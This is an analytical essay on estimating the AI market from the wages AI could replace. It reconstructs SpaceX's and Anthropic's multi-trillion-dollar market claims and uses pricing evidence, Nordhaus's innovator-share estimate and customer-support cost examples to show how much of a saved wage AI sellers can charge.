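# Sizing the AI market by the wages it could replace: weaknesses, cross-checks and consequences

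## What a wage-based market estimate says

A wage-based estimate sizes the market for artificial intelligence by multiplying a wage bill by the share of the work that AI might take over. The wage bill is everything employers pay for labor in a year in one occupation, one country or the whole world. Venture capital firms have used this method since about 2024, and the results usually run to trillions of dollars.

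The method became widely known in August 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was likely to tell investors that its market exceeded $30 trillion a year. Anthropic was then preparing its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The figure is close to the gross domestic product (GDP) of the United States, about $32.5 trillion, and Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’* that it is about a quarter of world GDP. Dina (2026) noted in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* that the 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500 share index had combined sales of $2.4 trillion in the previous year, less than a twelfth of Anthropic's figure.

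The $30 trillion is a total addressable market (TAM), the yearly revenue a seller would have if it won every customer in its market. It is an upper limit rather than a forecast, and companies going public have long cited large TAMs. In 2019, Uber claimed one of about $6 trillion by counting the value of every mile people travel by car and public transport. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026, claimed a much larger one in its IPO filing. Reuters' *SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* reports that the filing put the TAM at up to $28.5 trillion, of which $26.5 trillion was AI, including $22.7 trillion for AI sold to businesses.

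Fred Hickey, who edits an investment newsletter, called Anthropic's number absurd, citing US GDP. That comparison is a little unfair, since Anthropic also sells abroad and world output is the better yardstick. Alex Brunicki, co-founder of the venture firm Backed VC, told Nolan that professional investors would read the number as something like a mission statement and build their own cash-flow models, while small investors might take it literally. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic prepares IPO pitch centered on a $30 trillion AI market*, reported that Anthropic meant to use the number to support a high valuation and continued heavy spending on infrastructure.

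The IPO went ahead in November and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). These results are weak evidence about the TAM either way, because buyers could also consider Anthropic's growth. Its run-rate revenue (the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year) had risen from roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion by the end of July.

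### From software budgets to wages

The traditional way to size a software company's market is to estimate software budgets from how many firms might buy, how many of their employees need a log-in, and what each log-in costs per year. Technology analyst Ben Bajarin, quoted in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026), puts spending on enterprise software outside China at almost $1.5 trillion a year. An AI company that captured all of it would have about a twentieth of Anthropic's reported $30 trillion market. US employers alone spend more than ten times as much on labor as these companies spend on software.

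So anyone who wants a very large number has a motive to count wages, but there is also a legitimate reason to count them, based on what the product does. Ordinary business software makes workers more productive and rarely replaces them outright. AI companies now sell agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and market them as doing the work itself, such as drafting legal documents or writing and reviewing code. According to Brunicki, the market for such a product "is essentially the labor market for that work output".

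In 2024 Foundation Capital, a Silicon Valley venture firm, named this idea "service as software", reversing "software as a service", the subscription model that software companies had used for two decades. It estimated the opportunity at $4.6 trillion by adding salaries in office functions such as sales and engineering to the fees companies pay outside service firms. In October 2024 Sonya Huang and Pat Grady of Sequoia Capital, another venture firm, made much the same argument. They wrote that the move to cloud software had been a $350 billion opportunity, but that AI companies turn labor into software, so their market is the services market, which is worth trillions of dollars.

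Wage-based estimates rest on the argument that AI sellers can compete for the money companies spend on employees and contractors, which is much more than they spend on software. A program that helps an employee answer customers is paid for from the software budget. An agent that settles a customer's complaint by itself does work the company used to pay a person to do, so the seller can charge for each settled complaint instead of each log-in.

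All of that seems right, but it doesn't follow that the budget a seller competes for is the size of its market. Email took over a lot of work that people used to pay the post office to do, and no email company ever collected the money they had spent on postage. Whether AI sellers will collect the wage depends on how much they can charge, which a wage bill doesn't show. Brunicki himself warned that customers might turn to specialized models built on cheaper open-source systems.

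### The formula

It helps to write the estimate out in full:

M = W × e × a × p

M is the yearly market for all AI sellers together, and W is the wage bill. The other three factors are fractions, and each needs a caveat.

The exposure, e, is the share of work, weighted by wages, that AI could do or speed up in principle. Suppose AI could do 60% of the work of a lawyer paid $150,000 and 20% of the work of a receptionist paid $50,000. The plain average is 40%, but the exposed pay is $90,000 plus $10,000, which is half of their combined $200,000, so e is 0.5. If AI only speeds up a task, cutting it from an hour to half an hour, the employer saves half the pay for that task, but e counts all of it. An estimate that treats exposed work as replaced work is therefore too high.

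Next comes the adoption share, a: the share of exposed work for which AI is actually in use by a given year. People often confuse this with the share of firms that have bought some AI, and the two can be very far apart. Half the companies in the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, Fried reports, and yet in the third quarter of 2026 those customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic. By a count of firms, adoption looks well advanced. By a count of money, it has barely begun. (Some of the gap may come from low prices and some from the work that customers give to rival AI companies, so spending alone cannot settle how much work AI is doing.)

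The price ratio, p, is what a customer pays the AI seller for each dollar of labor cost replaced. If handling an insurance claim takes $50 of staff time and an AI company does it for $5, p is 0.1. Normally p cannot go much above 1 unless the AI is faster or better, because a customer who can still hire a person at the old wage has no reason to pay more. Competition between AI sellers can push p far below 1.

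Estimating a single company's revenue requires one more factor, the company's share of M. A TAM sets that share to 1 by definition, and also sets a to 1 because it assumes that every possible customer buys. Both choices are legitimate for a ceiling as long as readers know about them. But the definition doesn't require setting p to 1, because the revenue from every customer still depends on the price they would pay. A forecaster who just adds up wages assumes, usually without saying so, that customers would pay the AI company everything they used to pay their staff.

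Anthropic's $30 trillion figure depends heavily on p. According to the Journal, Anthropic based the figure on all the work that AI models could complete. If labor takes about half of world output, roughly as it does in the United States, the world wage bill is about $60 trillion out of a GDP of about $120 trillion. A $30 trillion market then requires e × a × p to equal one half. With a and p both at 1, this means AI could do work that earns half of all the pay in the world, which is at least arguable. With p at 0.1, the market would be only $6 trillion even if AI did every job on Earth.

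### A running example

In the United States, for example, wages, salaries and benefits come to just under half of gross domestic income, which is GDP counted from the income side. GDP is $32.5 trillion, so W is about $16 trillion.

Suppose e = 0.4 and a = 0.5, which are illustrative values, not findings. AI could then do or speed up work that earns 40% of US pay, and employers would use it for half of that work. The pay for the work AI takes over would be $16 trillion × 0.4 × 0.5 = $3.2 trillion. The market would also be $3.2 trillion if p = 1, but only $320 billion if p = 0.1.

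The whole wage bill is fifty times that last number, and a headline could use either figure or any in between. "US employers spend $16 trillion on labor" is true, and "AI could do or speed up $6.4 trillion of work" is also true on these assumptions. Both are annual dollar figures, so they can be mistaken for the size of the AI market when they appear in a discussion of AI.

The factors are multiplied together, so errors in them multiply too. Suppose e, a and p in the $320 billion case could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If all three are too high, the market is $40 billion. If all three are too low, it is $2.56 trillion. The low end already looks wrong, because Anthropic's worldwide revenue alone was running at more than $65 billion a year in July 2026. Choosing cautious values for every factor would have produced an estimate that was too low.

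The factors also depend on one another. At p = 1, switching to AI takes some trouble and saves the customer nothing, so it is hard to see why employers would hand over half of the exposed work. The $3.2 trillion version therefore assumes a price that would probably prevent the level of adoption it also assumes. A lower p makes a higher value of a more likely. W may change too, if AI affects wages or employment. W also leaves out work that nobody does today because paying a person to do it would cost too much. AI companies can sell into that work as well, which is one way a wage-based estimate can be too small.

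### Who ends up with the money

"The AI market" can refer to four different quantities. The value of the work is what the finished output is worth to the customer. Employers do not knowingly pay more for work than it is worth to them, so the $3.2 trillion of pay in the running example is a rough minimum for this value. The seller's revenue is the part of the $3.2 trillion that the customer pays to the AI company, and the customer's saving is the rest. The seller's profit is what remains of the revenue after the company pays for computing, staff and everything else.

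If AI companies spend $288 billion a year to do the work in the example, their profit margin at p = 0.1 is 10%.

| | p = 1 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the work AI takes over | $3.2 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| Sellers' revenue | $3.2 trillion | $320 billion |
| Customers' saving, before their own costs of switching | $0 | $2.88 trillion |
| Sellers' profit | $2.91 trillion | $32 billion |

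The saving and the profit add up to $2.91 trillion in both columns. The price ratio determines who gets the economic gain from handing this work to AI, but doesn't change the size of that gain, at least while adoption stays fixed. So a person can consistently believe that AI will do trillions of dollars' worth of work and that AI companies will be a mediocre investment. In the right-hand column, nearly all the benefit goes to the companies that buy AI, and perhaps in time to their customers through lower prices.

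Aswath Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, argues that AI's advocates look only at the huge potential market and its skeptics only at the huge upfront investment. In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, Damodaran (2026) complains that TAM has become "a gaming tool" for founders, venture capitalists and bankers, and describes the $22 trillion that bankers estimated for xAI as more hallucination than estimate. He proposes the slower approach of accepting that AI will have a big market, then asking what revenue a particular company can get from it and what the company must spend to earn that revenue. He expects the answer to vary by product, with costs falling for basic, mass-market AI but proving harder to cut for the powerful tools that companies sell as replacements for highly paid people.

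Anthropic's accounts show that revenue and profit can differ widely, and that profit depends on how it is defined. In the first half of 2026 the company had revenue of $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, lists three results for the same period: a net loss of $80.7 billion, most of it an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that convert into shares; an operating loss of $693 million; and an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion (a margin of about 10%), which excludes the cost of share-based pay and non-cash gifts to charity.

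The operating figures are the ones relevant to the formula, and they have been improving. But Anthropic has committed to $637 billion of computing under multiyear contracts that include minimum payments regardless of how much capacity it uses, while many of its customers pay by usage and make no multiyear commitment. If a or p is lower than the company planned for, its revenue falls while much of its computing bill stays the same.

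## Rebuilding the published estimates from their inputs

Companies that publish a market figure rarely show the multiplication behind it. Usually a prospectus gives the total, with a paragraph on method nearby and a list of sources elsewhere. From these, a reader can often come close to reproducing the original calculation. Five steps cover most of the reconstruction.

1. Find the source of the base. Every estimate starts from some quantity, such as a wage bill, a count of households or a forecast of electricity use. Look it up where the company found it, and check that it measures what customers pay to sellers. Many of the largest economic statistics measure something else.
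2. Find the year of each input. A price from 2025 multiplied by a quantity from 2030 gives the market of no year at all.
3. Look for money that the estimate counts twice. This happens easily when a company adds up several markets and the sellers in one of them are buyers in another.
4. Work out which factors the company set to 1. Any TAM sets the adoption share to 1, so the thing to look for is the price: what would each customer have to pay, and would they?
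5. Read the risk section. Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors can sue over misleading statements in it, so the company's lawyers list weaknesses there that its salespeople leave out.

### SpaceX's seven markets

The $28.5 trillion market in SpaceX's May 2026 prospectus is a good estimate to rebuild because the company broke it into parts. *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists $370 billion for space and $1.6 trillion for internet and mobile connections by satellite alongside the AI markets. All of these figures exclude China and Russia. The total is about 1,500 times SpaceX's 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. Most of that revenue came from Starlink, its satellite internet business, but AI made up 93% of the market it described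 to investors, as Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) points out.

A financial newsletter, capefearadvisors, in *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, rebuilt the seven lines from the sources that SpaceX cites. The results look like this:

| Line | SpaceX's figure | Probable inputs | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI applications | $22.7 trillion | Size of the world's digital economy | Does not measure software sales |
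| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion | Data center power in 2030 × chip rental price in 2025 | Mixes years |
| Starlink broadband | $870 billion | 1.75 billion households × $42 a month | Every household subscribes |
| Consumer AI subscriptions | $760 billion | 5.5 billion people × $11.75 a month | Everyone aged ten or over subscribes |
| Starlink Mobile | $740 billion | 6.5 billion phones × $9.50 a month | Every phone owner pays for backup coverage |
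| Digital advertising | $600 billion | World spending on digital ads in 2025 | Google and Meta already collect most of it |
| Space | $370 billion | A research firm's estimate for launches, satellites and related services | Little; this is the best supported line |

SpaceX did not publish the monthly prices, and the newsletter seems to have chosen them to reproduce SpaceX's totals. Adjusting one free number can produce any total, so the match is no evidence that SpaceX used $42. The $42 does show what the average household would have to pay to reach the total if every household signed up. SpaceX's broadband figure is about twice what Omdia, a research firm that SpaceX cites, projects for the entire fixed broadband market in 2030.

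Starlink's accounts suggest why such a market would be hard to reach. Its average monthly revenue per subscriber fell from $99 in 2023 to $66 in early 2026 as it moved into poorer countries. It gained customers at lower prices, so a and p depend on each other, which a single multiplication does not account for.

### The $22.7 trillion line

Four-fifths of SpaceX's total is "enterprise applications", meaning AI sold to businesses. According to the newsletter capefearadvisors, this estimate is not based on wages. SpaceX's list of 41 sources includes *Digital Economy Trends 2026*, a report from the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), an intergovernmental body that Saudi Arabia and five other countries founded in 2020. The newsletter gives the DCO's estimate of the world's digital economy as about $22.7 trillion, or a fifth of world output.

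The DCO counts any economic activity that relies on digital technology or is significantly enhanced by it. This includes telephone networks, online shopping, digital banking, streaming and online education. Very little of this money is available to a seller of business software. When a shop sells a pair of shoes online for $80, the sale counts as part of the digital economy, but the shop might spend only a dollar or two of it on software. The forecasts that the newsletter collected for the whole enterprise software market in 2030 range from $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion, so SpaceX's figure is 16 to 20 times larger.

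The case for tracing SpaceX's $22.7 trillion to the DCO rests on the two numbers being equal and on the DCO report appearing in the source list. In the passages on method that the newsletter quotes, SpaceX does not name the DCO as the source of that figure. It links its space estimate to the research firm Novaspace, and its AI estimates to projections of data center demand from sources including the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

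SpaceX told investors that its global figures exclude China and Russia, but the DCO's figure covers the whole world. Removing China's digital economy should have lowered the total by trillions of dollars, so either SpaceX didn't apply the exclusion to its largest line item or the two figures match by coincidence.

The digital economy is the likelier source of the figure, since a three-digit match with a report on the company's own list is unlikely to be luck. But an ordinary-looking wage-based estimate can produce about the same number. World output is about $120 trillion, or roughly $97 trillion without China and Russia. If half of that goes to labor, the wage bill is about $48.5 trillion, and an exposure of 47% gives about $22.7 trillion. The two readings describe very different markets, and an investor who has only SpaceX's description of its method can't rule out either.

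If the DCO reading is right, the total also counts a lot of money twice. Telecommunications, data centers, online advertising and AI are all part of the DCO's digital economy. SpaceX then adds its broadband, mobile, AI infrastructure, subscription and advertising lines on top, which come to $5.4 trillion. Taking them out would lower the total to about $23.1 trillion. (This is the largest possible correction, because some of those lines look ahead to 2030 and the DCO's figure does not.)

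Adding the market for AI applications to the market for AI infrastructure creates a subtler double count, as SpaceX's own business with Anthropic illustrates. Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX, and Fried reports that the payments could reach $3.1 billion a month. If a law firm pays Anthropic $100 for drafting work and Anthropic passes $30 of it to SpaceX, the two markets add up to $130, although the law firm spent only $100. Each market is legitimate on its own, but the total counts the $30 twice.

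### The price of a chip in 2030

The $2.4 trillion infrastructure line is the one where a reader can check the arithmetic most fully. In the reconstruction by capefearadvisors, it begins with a RAND projection that data centers worldwide will need about 235 gigawatts of power by 2030. The steps after that are:

- If 70% of the power goes to AI, AI gets 164.5 gigawatts.
- At 1.3 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling, that runs 126.5 million chips.
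- If customers rent each chip 80% of the time, it earns money for 7,008 hours a year.
- At $3.33 an hour, the chips bring in $2.95 trillion a year.

The result is almost a quarter higher than SpaceX's figure. The newsletter attributes the gap to small differences in the inputs. Leaving out China and Russia could explain it just as well, since cutting 19% of the world's capacity would reduce $2.95 trillion to $2.4 trillion.

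The $3.33 is the median hourly rent in 2025 for an H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022 and that rented for about $8 an hour in early 2023. So SpaceX seems to have taken a price that had fallen by more than half in under three years and held it constant for the next five. The newsletter proposes $1.75 an hour for 2030 and puts the market at $1.24 trillion, but its own inputs give $1.55 trillion. Its figure is close to the roughly $1.26 trillion that comes from shrinking SpaceX's $2.4 trillion in proportion to the price. The lower rent reduces the market by 47% whichever starting figure is used.

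Even $1.75 might be too high. The rent fell by about 27% a year between early 2023 and late 2025, and five more years at that rate would bring it below 70 cents. The market would then be about $600 billion.

There is a good argument on SpaceX's side, though. The rent on an H100 falls partly because better chips come out, and the data centers of 2030 will be full of them. Since the calculation starts from gigawatts, it depends on how much a gigawatt of computing earns, whatever the hardware. SpaceX's $2.4 trillion spread over 164.5 gigawatts is $14.6 billion per gigawatt per year.

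A contract in the same prospectus provides a check on that. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, when SpaceX's two AI data centers could draw about 1.0 gigawatt together. Even if Anthropic had rented every chip in both, it would have been paying about $15 billion a year per gigawatt. So at least one very large customer was paying roughly the price that SpaceX's market figure requires. SpaceX is still adding capacity, which would lower the price per gigawatt if Anthropic's share grows with it.

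That makes the frozen price reasonable for 2026 but risky for 2030. If the industry builds 164.5 gigawatts of data centers, owners will compete for customers, and rents should fall. The high quantity and the high price are each plausible, but much less so together. The newsletter gathered forecasts from McKinsey, Bain and Goldman Sachs that put the entire AI market in 2030, including applications, at between $1 trillion and $2 trillion.

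SpaceX does not say which year its $28.5 trillion estimate refers to. Its inputs include a 2025 price, a 2026 measure of the digital economy and a 2030 power forecast. The company calls this market the largest "in human history", but warns in its risk section that its market estimates "may prove to be inaccurate" and that the AI figures depend on its internal assumptions about utilization and pricing.

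### Anthropic's $30 trillion

The same five steps can rebuild much less of Anthropic's estimate, because the figure reached the public secondhand. The Wall Street Journal's sources described only the base, which is all the work that AI models could complete, and gave no breakdown, year or price.

Most readers took this to mean wages, though that interpretation came from Brunicki, not the company. Nolan's article mentions law, accounting, engineering and outsourced business services as examples of fields where AI could replace people. Those fields can't be the whole base, since their pay doesn't add up to $30 trillion by any sensible count. Anthropic must have included a far wider range of jobs, or something other than pay.

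Anthropic does not offer its models in China or Russia. Without those countries, the wage bill is about $48.5 trillion, so e × a × p has to be 0.62 rather than one half to reach $30 trillion. Even with a and p both at 1, AI would have to be able to do 62% of all paid work in the remaining countries, including manual work. Nolan reports that Anthropic hopes to reach nearly $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade, which is 0.7% of $30 trillion.

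The evidence for the $30 trillion figure is still the August reporting, and it would be a mistake to cite it as something Anthropic stated in its prospectus. Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on October 26, 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, lists ten main takeaways, on matters such as the founders' voting control, the company's computing commitments and its plan to use AI to improve AI, but none about the size of the market. The difference matters because a registration statement comes with a stated method and a risk section, unlike a company's plans for what to tell investors.

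Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), also changed after it was first published. Its cover carries the standard warning that the information is incomplete and may change, and an amendment in early November added third-quarter results. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported these as revenue of $17 billion and a return to an operating loss. Companies can also make the case for a big market outside the filing, in the presentations to investors known as a roadshow. One chapter of the video on Anthropic's IPO website is titled "Our opportunity and core advantages".

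Two details in Anthropic's filing matter for any estimate of the AI market. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Fried reports, so adding cloud spending to AI spending may count some purchases twice. And between 5% and 7% of its revenue in the first nine months came from customers who were breaking its rules. Some outside experts think many of them were querying Claude on a huge scale to train their own models. Because these customers may be using Claude to build a cheaper substitute, their spending is a poor guide to lasting demand.

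### Uber, twice

Estimates of this kind are hard to judge in advance, but those made for Uber can now be checked, and they are useful because some were too high and others too low.

In June 2014 Damodaran valued Uber at about $5.9 billion, when investors had just bought in at roughly $17 billion. He estimated that people worldwide spent $100 billion a year on taxis and hired cars, and assumed that Uber would win about 10% of that market and keep a fifth of each fare. A few weeks later Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark, replied that this starting figure was wrong. Gurley had an interest, since Benchmark had backed Uber early and he sat on its board, but his reasoning did not depend on it.

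Gurley argued that the taxi market of 2014 was small partly because taxis were bad. If a car comes in five minutes, costs less and needs no cash, people will take rides they would never have taken by taxi, and some will decide not to own a car. By this reasoning, the relevant market was many times larger than Damodaran's estimate, worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year and possibly more than a trillion.

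Ten years later, Gurley looks closer to the truth. Riders paid about $83 billion for Uber trips in 2024, almost as much as Damodaran had counted for every taxi and hired car in the world. Damodaran did allow for some growth in the taxi market, but far too little to close the gap. To his credit, he changed his mind quickly, and by late 2015 he had widened his definition of the market and raised his valuation to about $23 billion.

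He mistakenly treated existing spending as the limit on future spending. Capping the AI market at today's software budgets or today's wages risks the same mistake.

When Uber went public in 2019, it made the opposite mistake on a larger scale. It counted the 11.9 trillion miles that people travel each year by car and public transport in 175 countries, and valued them at $5.7 trillion, usually rounded to $6 trillion. Dina recalls that Wall Street thought this aggressive even then. The same year, the office rental company WeWork claimed a $3 trillion market in an offering that it soon abandoned.

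Dividing Uber's market estimate by the miles it counted gives 48 cents a mile, which is about what it costs to drive one's own car or take a bus. A ride with a paid driver cost several times as much in American cities. Uber had counted every mile that people travel, but at a price too low for it to supply most of them. It also published a smaller estimate of $2.5 trillion for the countries it already served, which has the same pricing problem.

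Riders paid Uber $83 billion in 2024, about 1.5% of the $5.7 trillion market claimed five years earlier. Falling short of a ceiling proves nothing by itself, and Uber still became a large and profitable company. But an investor who had cautiously forecast 5% of the claimed market would have expected riders to pay more than three times as much.

Uber's customers paid about $163 billion for rides, food delivery and freight in 2024, while Uber's revenue was $44 billion. Most of the rest went to drivers, couriers and restaurants. A company that sells AI labor has no drivers to pay, which is a large part of its appeal to investors. But its customers know that, and they will want to keep some of the saving.

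## Testing the price: how much of a saved wage a seller can charge

Anthropic's prospectus cites more than $40 trillion of economic value that knowledge workers (people who mainly handle information) generate each year, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026). Lorica is more interested in how much of this value Anthropic can capture. In the formula, that depends largely on the price ratio, p.

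Staff pay normally sets the upper limit on that ratio, and in the long run the seller's own costs set the lower one. Take the insurance claim that costs $50 in staff time or $5 from an AI company, and suppose that the company's own cost is $2. Handing the claim to AI then saves $48 in all, of which the AI company keeps $3 and the insurer $45. In general,

p = c + s × (1 − c)

where c is the seller's cost for each dollar of labor replaced and s is the seller's share of the gain. Here c is 0.04, s is about 0.06 and p is 0.1.

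Competition lowers s. If only one company could handle claims with AI, it could charge $45 and the insurer would still save $5. Once another company has a similar model, it can win the business by charging $30, the first can win it back at $20, and both have a reason to keep cutting the price until it is a little above $2. The clerk's wage doesn't affect that final price. If clerks earned twice as much, the insurer would still pay a little over $2 per claim and would save more, but a wage-based estimate of the market would double.

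### The share that innovators keep

The best-known estimate of s for a whole economy comes from William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), which covers US businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. Nordhaus reasoned that if innovators kept much of the value they created, profits would rise noticeably with productivity. He concluded that innovators kept about 2.2% of the gains and that nearly all the rest went to consumers. In his model, an innovator captures about 7% of the gain at the start, then loses about a fifth of that advantage every year as rivals catch up.

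Multiplying a wage bill by 2% understates the market, because Nordhaus measured profit as a share of the gain, while p measures revenue, which also has to cover the seller's costs. In the running example, sellers spend $288 billion to do work that used to cost $3.2 trillion, so c is 0.09. If s is 2.2%, p is 0.11 and revenue is about $352 billion. If s is the initial 7%, p is about 0.15 and revenue is about $490 billion.

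Nordhaus's figure is an average over every kind of innovation, so a few companies could keep far more, and his data end before Google and Facebook became very large. But a forecaster who sets p to 1 assumes that AI companies will keep the entire gain, about 45 times the historical average share.

### Falling prices for the same ability

Outsiders can't easily observe what it costs an AI company to run its models, but they can observe what customers pay for a given level of ability, and that has dropped fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The study tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) in mathematics, science and games such as chess. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.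 In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

The decline in cost slows from a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, s starts high and falls sharply, much as in Nordhaus's model but within months.

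*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) gives a different estimate of the fall, five to ten times a year. It also cites research in which the expected cost of a correct answer fell 24-fold a year on one set of math problems but only about threefold on another, so the rate depends on the test used.

The most serious challenge to the 13-fold figure comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which builds a price index of the kind statisticians use for computers. It matches 21,024 list prices with a scale of model ability fitted to thousands of benchmark scores, then estimates how the price of a fixed level of ability changed between January 2025 and July 2026. That price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%, whereas a 13-fold drop would be 92%. The index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

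Both results can be right because they describe different buyers. Epoch's measure suits a company that needs invoices sorted to a fixed standard and can switch to the cheapest model that meets it. Zhu's index follows list prices across the whole range of models, where most of the improvement comes as better models at similar prices. The average list price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year. So a company that always buys the newest model gets a much better product each year for about the same price per token (the small chunks of text that AI companies bill for).

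Neither study measures the price of a finished piece of work very well. Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price per completed task fell, but the per-task data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, so they can't test Epoch's result. Both studies also depend on benchmarks. Zhu found signs that answers to six benchmarks had leaked into training data, and dropping those six cut the estimated price decline by roughly half under two of the three ways of handling measurement error. Roodman and Bye warn against reading Epoch's figure as exact.

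Open-weight models, like falling costs, push prices down. Anyone can download their trained parameters, so any company with chips can offer them, and none can charge much more than the cost of computing. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. A company that sells a fixed level of ability therefore has about a year before customers can run an equivalent model on a desktop computer.

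OpenAI responded to this kind of pressure in late July 2026 by cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that of a related model, Terra, by 20%. *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* ("OpenAI's rapid growth hits the brakes"; 张, 2026) links the cuts to competition from open models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek and to customers watching their AI spending more closely. The cuts came at the end of the period Zhu studied, so the flat prices of early 2026 may not have lasted.

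### What a resolved customer query costs

Customer support is a good place to measure p, because companies adopted AI there early and vendors sell a unit of work that people also do. F-Prime's *How much labor spend will AI capture?* starts with a typical support budget. About 40% is fixed cost, such as managers and technology, and 60% pays the people who answer queries. AI has handled about half of chats and emails from the start, and companies aim for 75%. Each query costs a company $5 to $10 in staff time, while vendors such as Sierra, Decagon and Maven often charge about $1. The vendors' price is 10% to 20% of the cost of the labor it replaces. That share is fairly low, which is more interesting because F-Prime is a venture capital firm.

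Published prices from other vendors were close to this in 2025. Intercom charged 99 cents for each query its AI agent resolved, and Zendesk charged $1.50 to customers who committed to a volume in advance. Salesforce launched its agent in late 2024 at $2 per conversation, whether or not the agent resolved it. If the agent resolves 60% of conversations, the price is $3.33 per resolution.

F-Prime concludes that 10% to 20% of labor spending is accessible to AI, but multiplying its own factors (60%, 50% to 75%, and 10% to 20%) gives 3% to 9% of the support budget. The 10% to 20% appears to be the price ratio alone, which would be the right answer only if AI did all the department's work, including the managers'.

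A full accounting also includes the costs that a price list leaves out. In this example, 100 queries would each take $7.50 of staff time, with fixed costs in F-Prime's proportion. The AI agent resolves 60 of them at $1 each and passes the other 40 back to people. The example assumes that those 40 cost $9 each, because they are harder than average and someone has to read what the AI has already told the customer. It also assumes $30 of staff time for checking transcripts and correcting the agent.

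| Cost of 100 queries | People only | People and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff answering queries | $750 | $360 |
| Staff supervising the AI | $0 | $30 |
| AI vendor's fee | $0 | $60 |
| Fixed costs | $500 | $500 |
| Total | $1,250 | $950 |

The company saves $300, or 24% of its budget. Its labor costs fall by $360, and the vendor gets $60 of that, so p is about 0.17. The vendor's revenue is just under 5% of the old budget. (It also has to pay for the model, often to one of the AI labs, so the lab's own price ratio is lower still.)

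In principle, the vendor could charge up to $6 per resolution, the price at which the company would break even. The $5 gap between that and the $1 it charges is a fair measure of how much competition lowers the price. Passing queries back is also expensive. If the agent resolves only 30 queries instead of 60, the company saves just $60, and below about 23 the agent costs more than it saves.

Mistakes can cost as much as the fee. If three of the 60 "resolved" queries were wrong answers that cost $20 each to put right, that adds another $60. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had a similar problem. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in a month, two-thirds of its service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much focus on cost had lowered quality, and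 Klarna began hiring people for customer service again. It kept the AI, and said later that year that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents.

Klarna's numbers also suggest that F-Prime's $5 to $10 may be too high for simple chats. Klarna expected the assistant to raise its 2024 profit by $40 million, or roughly $1.50 per conversation. If a chat takes $2.50 of staff time and a vendor charges $1 to handle it, p is 0.4. The vendor still earns $1, and p is higher only because the labor costs less.

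Two other deployments had opposite results. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot was reducing calls. The staff union said that call volumes were rising, and in August the bank apologized and withdrew the cuts. In September 2025 Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said that AI agents had allowed the company to reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. That 44% cut is close to the 45% maximum in F-Prime's framework (75% of the 60% that goes to answering queries). But Benioff was also selling the product, and Salesforce moved some of those people to other jobs. Both cases are about how much work AI can take over, and neither gives a reason to think that a vendor could charge close to the full wage.

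### The running example at these prices

Sellers in the running example would take in $320 billion to $640 billion a year if p is between 0.1 and 0.2, F-Prime's range. At the support example's p of 0.17, they would take in about $540 billion. Even if AI did all the work behind the $40 trillion in Anthropic's prospectus, sellers would take in less than $7 trillion at that p.

These figures use today's prices, but the formula also shows what might happen as costs fall. Suppose the sellers' costs in the example dropped 13-fold in a year, as Epoch's measure did, and they still kept Nordhaus's 2.2% of the gain. Then c would go from 0.09 to 0.007 and p from 0.11 to about 0.03. Revenue would shrink from $352 billion to about $92 billion for the same work, but profit would rise slightly, from $64 billion to $70 billion, because there would be more gain to share. This is an extreme case, since a seller's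 costs include staff and research as well as computing, and lower prices would lead customers to hand over more work. But it shows how AI could become more useful while a market estimate based on revenue fell.

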